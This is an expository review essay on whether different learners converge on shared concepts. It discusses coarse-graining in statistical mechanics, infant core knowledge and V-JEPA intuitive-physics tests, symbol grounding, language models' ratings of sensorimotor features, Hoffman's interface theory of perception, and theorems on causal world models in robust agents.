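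Critics also object that entropy depends on an arbitrary unit, but the choice of unit doesn't affect the differences in entropy between states. To count the arrangements of a gas, physicists divide the possibilities into small cells of whatever size they choose. If a state of the gas covers $W$ cells, its entropy is $k\log W$, where $k$ is a constant. Cutting every cell in half doubles $W$ for every state, so every entropy rises by the same amount, $k\log 2$.

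Another complaint is that the usual derivation of equilibrium assumes particles that don't interact, so it doesn't cover liquids and solids. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* describes Werndl and Frigg's alternative, which does cover them and defines equilibrium as the large-scale state in which a system spends most of its time. This definition still requires first specifying which variables, such as pressure and temperature, define the large-scale states.

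So the choice of coarse-graining is less free than the critics suggest, but some freedom remains. Physicists can describe the same gas by its overall temperature or, in more detail, by how its density varies from place to place, and both descriptions work well. *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (2014) makes the choice explicit by first defining the benefit a compressed description should bring and then looking for the description that brings the most. Learners with different goals may therefore arrive at different descriptions.

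### The patchwork of physics

The premise about physical theories is that moving from one scale to another often requires new concepts. Ray optics treats light as straight lines and works well when the wavelength is very short. But wave optics doesn't turn smoothly into ray optics as the wavelength shrinks. Where rays bunch together, as in the bright curves on the floor of a swimming pool, ray optics predicts infinite brightness, while the light actually forms fine fringes that ray optics alone can't describe. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that such borderline cases need ideas from both theories. Physicists face similar difficulties in getting from quantum to classical mechanics, and from general relativity to Newton's theory of gravity.

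If physics is like this, adding data from more scales may never produce one unified representation. A learner might instead end up with several representations, each good in its own area. This counts against the hope that all learning leads to a single simple picture.

However, it doesn't follow that learners will disagree. Two civilisations could both discover ray optics and wave optics, find that the two fit together badly, and so share the same patchwork of theories. They would differ only if they had worked at different scales, and *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* already includes scale as one of its layers.

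### Replies from the convergence side

In the comments on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a defender of natural abstractions says the pressures that matter are close to universal, because every learner needs to predict well and to save time and memory. The defender concedes that if learners had to share much more than this before they agreed, the natural abstractions hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting. Another commenter, on a later copy of the essay, doubts that the two views compete. This commenter argues that wings evolved several times because physical laws allow only certain ways of flying, so the convergence of wings and the physics of flight are two aspects of the same phenomenon.

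That is fair as far as it goes, since the middle position needs the world to have some structure too. The views still differ about how much a learner's circumstances can change before its concepts do. On the stronger view, a capable learner with other senses and other goals would still find most of our concepts useful. (The same defender makes an exception for "good", guessing that different kinds of learner won't converge on the human concept.)

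A reply to *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that capability matters, because people can't see infrared or radio waves but formed concepts of both as their abilities grew. Another commenter mentions Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and learned to speak through her other senses. Her case is good evidence that a learner can do without particular senses, but she had a human brain and human teachers, so it doesn't show which of the two views is right.

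On this account, goals matter less as learners become more capable, because reasoning that is correct and uses little computation has to rely on natural abstractions. A system can avoid them by simulating every atom, but that takes an enormous amount of computation, and trying to save computation without natural abstractions leads to mistakes.

The defenders must also answer the objection that similarity depends on a choice of dimensions. Colours that lie close together when a computer stores them as amounts of red, green and blue may lie far apart when it stores them by hue, saturation and lightness. Two learners might share a concept only because they happened to use similar dimensions.

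Their answer is that information theory needs no distances. If $I(X;Y)$ is the amount of information that $X$ and $Y$ reveal about each other, then

$$I(g(X);h(Y))=I(X;Y)$$

for any reversible ways $g$ and $h$ of rewriting the two quantities. One defender gives the example of dots that come from two sources and are then stretched and bent until no clusters remain. The shortest description of the dots still mentions two sources, and one can still guess fairly well which source each dot came from.

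This deals with the choice of units but not with the choice of parts. When two dice are thrown, knowing one result doesn't help predict the other. Someone could record the same throws as the number on the first die and the total without losing information, but then knowing one number would help predict the other. Whether two parts of the world share information therefore depends on how one divides the world into parts. The same defender proposes to study all possible ways of grouping the inputs at once, together with their probabilities. That would avoid choosing one grouping in advance, but the probabilities would still depend on which inputs the learner receives.

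### Learners with no human data in common

Both views predict that models trained on photographs and text from the internet will agree, so more agreement among such models can't decide between them. A test that could would need to compare learners that share no human-made data. For example, one system might learn from human text and another from echoes that it gathers while exploring the sea floor. The learners should also differ in design, because shared inductive biases could produce agreement even without shared data.

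If the middle position is right, any learners that share our physics should agree about number, cause and objects, so agreement on these would not be enough to favour the more ambitious view. The two views differ over more specific concepts, such as "fish" or "shipwreck". If the sea-floor system divided up these things much as people do, without any human labels or descriptions, that would be strong evidence for the more ambitious view. If its concepts were accurate and useful but grouped things differently from ours, the middle position would be more plausible.

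A defender could dismiss such a failure by saying that the system wasn't capable enough, because natural abstractions are supposed to appear reliably only in systems with broad abilities. This makes the stronger view hard to refute at present, when the most broadly capable AI systems learn from human text. But the reply to *Abstractions are not Natural* makes a prediction about weaker systems. If natural abstractions form a discrete set, as Wentworth thinks, then even narrow learners should use abstractions from that set. Researchers could test this by gradually changing a system's goal or senses. The stronger view predicts that the system's concepts will stay the same for a while and then change abruptly, rather than shift smoothly.

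## The view that human concepts need innate foundations or a body

On the middle position, aliens who shared our physics and scale should have the concept of a solid object. Some psychologists instead think people have this concept because evolution built it into the infant brain. Others hold that concepts depend on a body, so a system that has never touched or smelled anything could use the word "rose" correctly and still lack the concept. On either view, a network that lacks these advantages and learns only from recordings or text should fall short of people in predictable ways.

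### Core knowledge

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that human thought grows out of a few systems of *core knowledge*, which appear early in life and are much older than our species. The system for objects leads infants to expect a thing to hold together as it moves, follow an unbroken path and not pass through other things. The system for agents leads them to expect people and animals to pursue goals. A system for number gives them a rough sense of quantity, so that at six months they can tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12. Another system represents the shape of the surrounding space. Toddlers who lose their bearings in a rectangular room search for a hidden toy in the two corners with the right shape, and ignore a coloured wall that they could use to pick the correct one.

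Babies can't answer questions, so psychologists often show them two similar events, one of them impossible, and measure how long they look at each. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman did this with five-month-olds and a screen that swung like a drawbridge. The babies watched the screen swing back and forth through a half-circle until they lost interest. An experimenter then put a box in the screen's path, where the rising screen would hide it. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, it swung through the full half-circle, as if the box were gone. The babies looked longer at the impossible event, even though it repeated the movement that had already bored them. A control experiment with the box beside the screen, out of its path, suggested that they weren't just attracted by the larger movement.

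A baby who finds the full swing odd must expect the box to go on existing while out of sight (*object permanence*) and the screen not to pass through it (*solidity*). But the experiment doesn't show that these expectations are innate, because a five-month-old has been awake for well over a thousand hours, which may be enough time to learn them. Evidence from animals helps a little. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) cites signs of a similar grasp of objects in primates, marine mammals, crows and chicks. Chicks are especially useful because experimenters can control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches.

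### Start-up software for machines

Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017) that machines need a similar start. They were struck by how little experience people need. In the Atari game Frostbite, the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A well-known network of the time practised the game for about 924 hours and still did less than a tenth as well as a professional games tester who had practised for two hours.

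A person who sees the game for the first time already knows about things to stand on and animals to avoid. Lake and his co-authors call this kind of knowledge "start-up software", and its two main parts are intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. A learner with both can explain new events by causes it already understands, so it needs fewer examples.

Later networks beat the tester's score, but with far more practice than he had, so the argument is mostly about how fast networks learn. It also leaves open whether children inherit the software or learn it in their first months, in which case a network might learn it too.

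### Learning physics by watching

V-JEPA, a video network from Meta, has no built-in concept of an object. It learns from videos with parts of the picture hidden. Its *encoder* turns the visible parts into lists of numbers, and its *predictor* uses these to predict the lists that the encoder would produce for the hidden parts. Training makes these predictions more accurate.

Garrido and colleagues gave V-JEPA a version of the infant experiments. The network received the first frames of a video and predicted its representation of the next ones. Its "surprise" was the size of the error,

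$$\text{surprise}=\lVert \hat z-z\rVert_1,$$

where $\hat z$ is the predicted list, $z$ is the list that the encoder produces from the actual frames, and the bars mean adding up the absolute differences. The videos came in pairs that differed in one impossible event, such as a ball that rolled behind a barrier and never came out. The network was right about a pair if its surprise was greater for the impossible video, so guessing would give 50%.

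V-JEPA was right about 98% of the pairs in a set called IntPhys, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel-lab. Untrained copies were close to chance. So were a network that predicted pixels and two chatbots that could take in video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Training on only 128 hours of video was enough for more than 70% on every property that the researchers checked in IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a learner doesn't need hard-wired core knowledge to understand intuitive physics. (They let each network see whatever number of past frames gave it the best score, so these results are close to the best each could do.)

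The results for individual properties are less impressive. Training a smaller version of V-JEPA raised its score for object permanence on IntPhys from 51% to 86%, but did not significantly improve its scores for solidity or collisions on the tests that covered them. The babies in the drawbridge experiment needed to grasp both permanence and solidity. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be rare in the training videos, or that a learner may have to handle objects to find out how they interact.

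### Learning from a child's point of view

V-JEPA learned from videos that are unlike anything a baby sees. Other researchers have trained networks on recordings from cameras that children wore on their heads. An early success was *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), by Wai Keen Vong and colleagues. Their network learned from 61 hours of recordings, made when the child was between 6 and 25 months old, to match the camera's images with the words people were saying at the time. Given a word and four pictures, it could then pick the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So a network can link some common words to things without a built-in system for objects. The test did not check whether the network represented a hidden ball as still existing.

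Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on recordings from three children, then tested its grasp of physics on a newer and harder set of videos. The videos show complex virtual scenes and cover object permanence, solidity, continuous movement and the constancy of an object's properties. *IntPhys 2* (2025), which introduced the videos, reports that most models perform at chance on them.

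| Learner | Video it learned from | Correct on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from three children's cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | The same recordings | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than a million hours of mixed video | 52% |
| People | | 96% |

Neither a child's viewpoint nor an enormous amount of video made much difference. Su and colleagues point out that 472 hours is far less than a child sees, and that the recordings leave out what the child was doing. A baby who pushes a cup knows that the push came from them. This information, which no network in the table had, may help the baby work out which movements cause which.

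A different kind of network learned much more from similar recordings. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained it on 868 hours of head-camera video, or about three months of waking life. The network receives one whole frame and at most a tenth of another, taken a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the patches from the later frame mainly help it work out what has moved.

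This lets the researchers find objects without teaching the network what an object is. They shift one small patch of a cup in the input, and the network predicts that the rest of the cup will move with it while the table stays still. They count whatever moves together as one object, which is close to Spelke's expectation that objects hold together. The network found objects about as well as some systems trained on human-drawn outlines.

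It also scored close to 100% on most parts of a test with a hand and one or two objects, which covered whether objects hold together, support one another and pass on a push. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks. V-JEPA 2 also scored close to 100%, but a copy trained on the children's recordings did not, so the method of learning matters when the data are limited. The test was fairly lenient, since a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real second frame than the first frame was. Aw and colleagues didn't test object permanence, because their network compares only two frames and has no memory of earlier ones.

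### What a network keeps of a hidden object

Surprise is an indirect way to find out whether a network represents something it can't see. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, looked for the hidden object in V-JEPA 2's predictions instead. They drew simple scenes in which a ball moves across the picture and then disappears from the network's view. In one version of the scene the ball continues along its path, and in the other it is gone. The two versions differ only in the hidden region. If $\hat z$ is what the network predicts for that region, the ball counts as present when

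$$\lVert \hat z-z_{\text{present}}\rVert_1<\lVert \hat z-z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1.$$

One size of V-JEPA 2 predicted the moving ball in 92% of scenes just after it was hidden and in none about a quarter of a second later. The other two sizes lost it almost as fast. When the ball had stopped before it disappeared, the three sizes kept it in 13% to 41% of scenes on average. Copying the last visible frame would have kept it in about 97%. When a box closed over the ball, a decoder could still recover information about what was inside from the encoder's output for the remaining 3.5 seconds. But after half a second, the same decoder found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes.

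These figures depend on how much of the scene is visible. With most of it hidden, as in V-JEPA 2's original training, one of the three model sizes kept the moving ball in its predictions for 1.1 seconds. A faint trace of the ball also remained in the predictions after they became closer to the version without it.

Xie and Alanwar then trained only the predictor, for 3,000 steps, on artificial scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. This raised how often it predicted the ball in the box from 5% to 100%. Further training on ordinary video also helped with moving objects, so permanence doesn't have to be learned from the box scenes. With one training method, though, the network mostly predicted that a hidden object had stopped where it disappeared, even if it had been moving.

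The box training also raised V-JEPA 2's score on the original IntPhys videos from 84% to 93%, but so did similar training without boxes. A high score on IntPhys is therefore poor evidence that a network represents hidden objects, which weakens the argument based on V-JEPA's score of 98%.

Another problem with surprise scores is that they usually average the error over the whole picture, so a network may be right about a pair because of something far from the impossible event. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, measured the error only where and when the violation became visible. For an early version of a network trained on children's recordings, this changed the result on 43 of 150 pairs. The version of V-JEPA that Su and colleagues had trained scored about 80% on one set of tests of continuous movement when the error was measured over the whole picture, but 54% when it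 was measured over the relevant part. But the same correction raised a larger network's score from 68% to 73%.

The error may also depend on the kind of movement rather than on whether the movement is possible. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, showed V-JEPA 2 a ball falling toward either a solid platform or a hole. On average, the error was greater when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, both over the hole, where stopping is impossible, and over the platform, where falling through is impossible.

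### The symbol grounding problem

Even a network with a perfect grasp of hidden objects might not know what the word "ball" means. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated this *symbol grounding problem* by asking how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition would lead only to more symbols, never to a thing. Harnad's solution is to connect some basic symbols to what the senses can pick out, and to build the others from those. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes could then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

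Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages very well. Then one islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't understand the instructions because it has never come across a coconut or a catapult. They think the same is true of a language model that learns only from text.

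Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, reply that text contains much more information about the world than this view suggests. People who describe a hike use words such as "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together because those things occur together in their experience. A photograph of a hike shows some of the same things together. Language models and image models should therefore arrange their concepts in similar ways, and a learner could match words to pictures by comparing the arrangements.

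Suppose a language model places "dog" at distance 1 from "wolf" and 9 from "teapot", and "wolf" at distance 8 from "teapot". An image model has three groups of pictures, A, B and C. The distance from A to B is 2, from A to C is 18, and from B to C is 16. Only one of the six ways to match the words with the groups keeps the distances in proportion, with A as dogs, B as wolves and C as teapots. If "dog" and "wolf" had both been at distance 9 from "teapot", and A and B had been equally far from C, this method could not have distinguished the dogs from the wolves.

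Ties of this kind become less likely as the number of concepts grows. Ramidi and Scharp describe a simulation in which a program had to match two new words with two new pictures by their relations to concepts it already knew. It was right about 80% of the time when it knew 21 concepts and about 90% when it knew 83. In another experiment, a program sorted pictures into ten named classes without any examples of which name went with which picture. It got 51% right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

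According to Ramidi and Scharp, the octopus could therefore use a camera to learn what the islanders are talking about. It would arrange the camera's pictures by similarity and match this arrangement to the islanders' words. It could then work out roughly what a coconut looks like without having seen one. This answers the objection that text contains only patterns of symbols. But the octopus needs the camera, which partly supports Harnad, since a few links to the senses can ground many other words.

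Ramidi and Scharp also argue that a language model's words have meaning even if the model has no camera, because the world caused the patterns in the text through the people who wrote it. They don't take the shared arrangement as evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, since the word for "dragon" has much the same neighbours in English and Portuguese even though dragons don't exist.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply differently, relying on teleosemantics, the view that a state's function settles what it is about. Many language models are trained further using people's ratings of their answers. If raters mark down "Paris is in Germany" because it is false, training will favour internal states that track where Paris is. Those states then have the function of tracking a fact about the world, so they are about Paris, even though the model has only received text.

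Raters can reward only what they believe, so if they all shared some mistake, training would favour states that tracked it. A sceptic could conclude that the states are about the raters' opinions. But a child who learns geography from a teacher is in much the same position, and few people would say that the child's thoughts about Paris are really about the teacher.

### What language models know about flowers

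Whether a model's words refer to anything is partly a philosophical question. It is easier to test whether a model without a body knows what people know through theirs. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares models' ratings of about 4,400 English words with ratings that thousands of people gave in earlier studies. The ratings cover six senses (including awareness of the inside of the body), movement of five parts of the body, and seven features with no direct link to the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. For example, people rated how much they experience a flower by smelling it, or through actions of the torso.

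The researchers asked four language models from OpenAI and Google nearly the same questions. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers had to ask how much "human beings" experience each thing. They then checked whether a model agreed with individual people at least as well as people agree with one another. The table shows how many features in each group passed this check.

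| Model | Other features | Senses | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (text and images) | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-3.5 (text only) | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini (text and images) | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM (text only) | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| **All four** | **16 of 28** | **4 of 24** | **2 of 20** |

The results are weakest for movement, as someone who thinks human concepts need a body would predict. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may seldom write about how they move when they interact with things, or that such knowledge may depend on moving. More detailed descriptions would help if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

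Training on images seems to have helped. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features closely related to vision, and this relation accounted for about 70% of the differences in improvement between features. When Gemini was compared with PaLM, the figure was 26%. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, and OpenAI has published few details of how it trained either model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the images.

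GPT-4's results are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the claim about bodies. Although it had no skin or hands, its ratings for touch and for hand and arm actions were closer to individual people's ratings than those people's ratings were to one another. People blind from birth also have colour concepts much like those of sighted people. A learner seems able to get much of what one sense provides from language and the other senses. But the ratings cover only how strongly people experience things through each sense or type of action. A model could give "rose" a high rating for smell without being able to tell the smell of a rose from that of a lemon.

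The OpenAI ratings date from 2023, so they show little about the best current models. However, Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

### Which foundations data can replace

Aw and colleagues distinguish innate knowledge, such as the concept of an object, from innate machinery for learning it. Their network has no built-in concept of an object, but its designers chose a task that makes movement easy to separate from appearance. V-JEPA 2 learned much less from the same recordings, so a learner with limited experience may need well-chosen machinery even if it doesn't need innate knowledge. This fits a modest version of Spelke's view. It doesn't show how human infants come to understand objects, because evolution may have built in what a network has to learn.

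There is good evidence that a network can learn from data how objects in plain view behave. It can learn from one child's recordings that things hold together and that a push moves them. Object permanence also seems learnable, since a little extra training produced it, though the usual training on huge amounts of video did not do so reliably. The evidence that networks can learn solidity is weaker, because V-JEPA showed no significant gain on it. These experiments did not test infants' other core systems, such as their sense of number or their expectation that people pursue goals.

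What a body adds is less clear. The networks trained on recordings from children's head cameras received images of the results of the children's actions, but no record of the actions themselves. Su and colleagues suggest adding data on movement, and some newer head-camera recordings include measurements of the camera's acceleration. If a network given this data learned that objects are solid, and one given only the images from the same number of hours did not, that would be good evidence that learners gain something from acting in the world that they don't get from watching it.

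## Does selection for usefulness lead to truthful representations?

Psychologists who credit babies with an early grasp of objects assume that solid objects exist, but Hoffman does not. In his view, a baby who expects a hidden box to go on existing has learned how the human interface works, and the box is an icon in that interface. He relies on evolutionary games and on the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem, in which organisms tuned to payoffs outcompete organisms tuned to the true state of the world. Critics have objected to his notion of truth, his choice of games and his use of evolution as a premise. The most damaging objection is that his organisms usually have only one goal.

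### Seeing payoffs accurately

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen argues that the games compare two kinds of accurate perception, rather than true perception with false perception. His note appears in *Evolution does not select for veridical perception*, a post on Brian Leiter's philosophy blog. One kritre accurately sees how much stuph a patch holds, while its rival accurately sees whether the patch is good to eat from and wins because the game rewards that knowledge.

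Hoffman replied in Leiter's follow-up post, *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception*. He says that payoffs aren't features of the world itself, because they would disappear if the organism did. He adds that one can tell whether percepts preserve the world's structure without deciding what they are about, just as engineers can correct errors in a message without knowing what it means.

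Cohen replies that the fact that he has a hand also depends on him, yet he can see it. Suppose a message uses one lantern to mean that the enemy is coming by land and two to mean by sea. Whether the message is accurate depends on counting all sea routes as the same. Similarly, someone has to decide whether four cans and five cans count as different before calling a robot's percept inaccurate.

Cohen has the better argument here, since a percept can be accurate about something that depends on the perceiver. But this does little to show that different learners will agree. Two species with different needs could each see their own payoffs accurately and still group the same things differently.

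The theorem also doesn't show that tracking the truth is a disadvantage. The Truth strategy treats its best guess as certain. An organism that kept all the probabilities would represent the world more truthfully and would make the same choices as Fitness-only. The disadvantage that the theorem identifies therefore comes from ignoring uncertainty.

Hoffman could say that an animal doesn't need the probabilities, because evolution could simply give it a value for each sensory state. In the example with three foods, the values were 5 for $x_1$ and 6.6 for $x_2$. But suppose that the food worth 20 becomes worthless. An animal that knows the probabilities can recalculate:

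$$F(x_1)=\tfrac{9}{13}\cdot 4+\tfrac{3}{13}\cdot 3\approx 3.5,\qquad F(x_2)=\tfrac15\cdot 4+\tfrac35\cdot 3=2.6.$$

It now chooses $x_1$, while an animal with only the old values still chooses $x_2$.

The psychologist John Hummel made a similar objection to the games. If the best quantity of a resource is 50 today and 75 tomorrow, he expects the organism that sees quantity to win. Singh and Prakash reply in *Exploring the interface theory of perception* that an interface may adapt just as quickly. That is possible, but the robots in Mark's simulation evolved their interface over 500 generations. An animal whose needs change within a day would need a faster way to change what it sees.

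### Are the games too special?

Barton Anderson, who studies visual perception, argues that Hoffman's conclusion holds only for the special case Hoffman considered. The simulated organisms adapt over generations, but real animals also correct imbalances during their lives. If soup with too much salt tasted the same as soup with too little, a cook would know that something was wrong but not whether to add salt or water. Anderson concludes that when a middle quantity is best, perception should still rise steadily with quantity, and only the animal's preference should peak in the middle.

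Hoffman and his colleagues reply that an animal can try something and notice whether things improve. They also point out that the value of a food depends on many vitamins, minerals and other contents. An animal couldn't track them all, but it can learn that eggs are better to eat than poison ivy.

This shows that an animal can survive without seeing quantity, but one that can't tell too much from too little may well try the wrong remedy first. On Hoffman's own definition, a payoff depends on the action as well as the state of the world. Adding salt helps when there is too little salt, and adding water helps when there is too much. Even a single need therefore creates two payoff functions, which together favour a percept that separates low from high.

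Leslie Allan (2022), in *Hoffman's Conscious Realism*, a self-published critique, objects to the number of colours in the games. With four equal colours, the boundary between two of them falls exactly on the best quantity. An odd number would put a single colour there. The kritres' payoffs, with the peak in the middle, show how much this matters:

| Number of equal shades | Sees quantity | Sees payoff |
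|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 31.3 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 32.4 |
| 4 | 31.3 | 32.8 |
| 5 | 32.2 | 33.0 |

Allan is right that the number of colours affects the margin, though seeing payoffs does better in every row. As the number of colours increases, both ways of seeing approach the same maximum of 33.3. An animal with very fine perception would therefore gain almost nothing by seeing payoffs instead of quantities, unless doing so also saved energy.

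### Relying on evolution

People learned about evolution by looking at fossils, finches and DNA. If perception doesn't show us the world as it is, Hoffman seems to have lost his evidence for evolution, the theory his argument starts from.

Allan follows Hoffman's replies over several years. In 2014, Hoffman and Prakash said they were claiming only that if perception evolved by natural selection, then percepts are about fitness. In 2015, Hoffman's group added that the argument concerns only perception, so our abilities in mathematics and logic might still be reliable. In 2018, Hoffman said he needed only the abstract algorithm at the core of evolutionary theory. He compared theories to ladders, which we sometimes kick away after climbing them.

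Allan finds none of these replies adequate. If the facts about organisms are wrong, correct calculations based on them will still give wrong results. And if organisms, DNA and food don't exist unperceived, natural selection has nothing to work on. Bagwell (2023), in *Debunking interface theory*, also argues that Hoffman's scepticism is self-defeating, and that the appeal to an abstract "Universal Darwinism" leads to a fatal dilemma. Pendaran Roberts, a commenter on Leiter's follow-up post, asks why selection would make mathematics and logic truthful if it didn't do the same for perception. He says that using mathematics and logic to check themselves is like testing a clock against itself.

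The objection is strong against the claim that ordinary objects don't exist. Hoffman can assume evolution to see what follows, but if it follows that there are no organisms, any of his assumptions could be mistaken. One of them, that all payoff functions are equally likely, is much easier to doubt than the existence of fossils.

The more modest claim that selection distorts perception in particular ways survives. For example, biologists discovered by observation that male jewel beetles mistake bottles for females. This discovery required human perception to be reliable only about beetles and bottles.

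### One way of seeing, many goals

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, accept that selection rewards only fitness, but point out that people use the same perception for many purposes. Someone looking at a branch may want firewood, a walking stick or a weapon, and a branch good for one purpose may be useless for another.

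They imagine a frog that lays its eggs in slightly salty water. The eggs die if the water is too fresh or too salty, so if laying eggs were its only goal, the frog should see salinity only as "middle" or "not middle". But the frog also eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious ones live in fresh water. A frog that sees only "middle" and "not middle" can't tell fresh pools from very salty ones, so it will often go hungry.

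Some made-up numbers show what the frog should see instead. Suppose a pool's salinity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. For laying eggs, the payoff is 50 at a salinity of 50 and falls steadily to 0 at either end. For feeding, it is 50 at a salinity of 0 and falls steadily to 0 at 100. The frog lays eggs half the time and feeds the other half. It chooses between two pools, sees each in one of two colours, and knows which colour is better on average for its current goal.

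| What the two colours separate | Eggs | Feeding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 75 from the rest | 31.3 | 25.0 | 28.1 |
| Below 50 from above 50 | 25.0 | 31.3 | 28.1 |
| Below 33 from above 33 | 27.8 | 30.6 | 29.2 |

No other way of using two colours gives a higher average, although a boundary at 67 does equally well. The frog that does best across both goals sees "lower" and "higher", which preserves the order of the salinities, even though it isn't the best at laying eggs.

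The feeding goal contributes to this result because its payoff falls steadily with salinity, which by itself favours representations that preserve order. Berke and colleagues excluded all goals of that kind from their simulations of evolution, which used a resource that came in 11 quantities. An organism saw each quantity as red or green, and it counted as veridical if a single boundary separated the red quantities from the green ones. Only about 1% of the possible ways of assigning the two colours were veridical.

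Each simulation started with 1,000 organisms that saw the quantities in random colours. In each of 100 rounds, the program drew a goal from a fixed set, and each organism chose among 2 to 11 quantities. The organism always knew the current goal and could act differently for different goals, but it always saw a given quantity in the same colour. Organisms with higher total payoffs had more offspring, and each colour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing when passed from parent to offspring. Berke and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each number of goals they tested and checked whether the most common way of seeing after 1,500 generations was veridical.

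| Number of goals | Simulations won by a veridical way of seeing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

With one goal, the simulations largely reproduced Hoffman's result. The few exceptions often arose because the best quantities happened to be near one end of the scale.

An animal may need far fewer than hundreds of goals to see truly, because many of the randomly drawn goals were much alike. In further simulations, Berke and colleagues used only two goals and varied how much their payoff curves overlapped. A veridical way of seeing won about 10% of the time when the curves were almost identical, 91% of the time when they overlapped by half, and every time when they overlapped by about a tenth.

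The reason is that different goals have little in common except the scale. Seeing the quantities 1 and 11 in the same colour helps only when both are about equally good or equally bad, as they are for laying eggs but not for feeding. But whatever the goal, neighbouring quantities usually have similar payoffs, so seeing them as alike is nearly always useful. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage would vanish if payoffs varied randomly from one quantity to the next.

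The same reasoning explains why an error that is useful for one purpose can be harmful for another. Suppose a predator 30 feet away looks only 20 feet away to its prey, which therefore flees sooner. A commenter on Leiter's first post, drawing on a paper by Christopher Stephens, notes that this helps only if the error is limited to predators. If everything looked closer than it was, the prey would also underestimate how far it had to go for food.

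### Could perception change with the goal?

Hoffman's theory could still hold if perception changed with the goal, so that the frog saw "middle" when it wanted to lay eggs and "fresh" when it was hungry. Berke and colleagues doubt that human vision works like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. If beliefs and goals can't change perception, the same perception has to serve every goal. Psychologists disagree about how far human perception is independent of beliefs and goals, and Berke and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on that independence.

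Singh and Prakash, responding to other critics, suggest that evolution probably produces several representations, each for a group of similar goals. A separate representation for each goal would require too many resources, and a single one would serve each goal badly. They also say that our percepts are broadly useful because they are tuned to many fitness functions rather than to truth.

In the simulations, though, the way of seeing that best served many goals also preserved order. Even separate representations would reveal something about the world. If the frog had one sense for "middle" and another for "lower half", together they would show which quarter of the scale a pool belonged to. Adding senses for other goals could narrow this down further but couldn't make it less precise.

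Singh and Prakash make the better point that when payoffs depend on several features of the world, a percept may mix those features so thoroughly that nobody could recover them from it. The simulations can't rule this out because they have only one feature. Berke and colleagues expect their result to extend to more features as long as the goals far outnumber the dimensions that an animal can perceive. If there are more dimensions than goals, each dimension can serve a single goal, and the pressure towards truth weakens.

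The result is also weaker than the phrase "perceive the world as it is" suggests. With 2,000 goals, 82% of the organisms saw the lower half of the scale in one colour and the upper half in the other, which preserves order but loses nearly everything else. The simulations also assume that the resource really lies on a scale, while Hoffman thinks that our most basic scales, such as distance and duration, belong to the interface. The simulations therefore show that having many goals pushes perception towards whatever structure affects the payoffs, but not that this structure consists of objects in space.

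### Theorems about capable agents

Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind support a similar conclusion for machines. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that has one fixed goal and must keep doing well at it as its surroundings change. They show that one can infer from the agent's choices which things in those surroundings cause which others.

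A simple case shows how choices can reveal what an agent has learned. Suppose that an agent wins a bet if it correctly says whether a lamp is on, and that the lamp is normally on with probability $\theta$. An experimenter announces that they will switch it on with probability $p$ and otherwise leave it alone. The best bet changes from "off" to "on" when

$$p+(1-p)\,\theta=\tfrac12.$$

If the agent changes its bet at $p=0.375$, then $\theta$ must be 0.2. Someone who had never seen the lamp could work this out from the bets alone. Richens and Everitt can recover both the probabilities and the causal links between variables by combining many such interventions.

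The agent's choice must not affect the things its score depends on, just as a bet on a lamp doesn't affect the lamp. The best choice must depend on the surroundings, and the agent must choose well under a very large range of interventions. For almost all tasks of this kind, the complete causal model of everything that affects the score can be worked out from the choices of an agent that always chooses optimally. If the agent falls slightly short of the best score, the model is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

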